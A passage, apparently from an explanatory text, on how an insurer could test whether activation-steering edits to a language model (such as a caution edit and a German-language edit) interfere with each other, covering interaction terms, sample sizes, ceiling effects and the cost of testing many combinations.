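The left side is the total change in caution from adding the German edit when the caution edit is already active. The bracket is the cross-effect, and the remainder is the interaction term from the earlier algebra. Suppose the caution score is 4 with no edit, 7 with the caution edit, 3.5 with the German edit and 5.5 with both. Adding the German edit to the caution edit lowers the score by 1.5, of which 0.5 is the cross-effect and 1 is interaction. Strengthening the caution edit might restore the lost caution, but the insurer would have to repeat the test to find out.

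*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses a design that would make such a test more trustworthy. It chooses the layer and strength for each behaviour on one set of prompts, while limiting how much the model's other abilities may suffer, and freezes those settings before the final evaluation. This avoids reporting the best result from a large search. The paper also compares the cosine between two directions with the measured effect that steering one behaviour has on the other. Repeating this comparison for many pairs would show how well the cosine works as a first filter.

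The interaction term combines four averages, each with its own sampling error, so estimating it precisely takes many prompts. If a constraint holds in about 80 percent of replies and the insurer uses 100 prompts, the interaction is uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way. Reducing that to 5 points takes almost 1,000 prompts. Using the same prompts in all four conditions can reduce the uncertainty, since some prompts are harder than others under every condition.

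Scores with an upper limit can also create an apparent interaction. If each of two edits alone raises a pass rate from 50 to 90 percent, adding their effects predicts an impossible 130 percent. Even if the combined edits reached 100 percent, the measured interaction would be −30 points. For deployment, the insurer should therefore also check whether each constraint still meets its required level.

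A test that measured only abstention would not have detected Lim and colleagues' result, so a screen needs to include harmful requests even when every edit comes from harmless data.

The insurer can test all eight combinations of three fixed constraints, including the unsteered model. If customers can switch twenty constraints on and off, testing the unsteered model, each edit alone and every pair takes 211 conditions, or 21,100 replies at 100 prompts per condition. The insurer would also need to test the larger combinations that customers can select.
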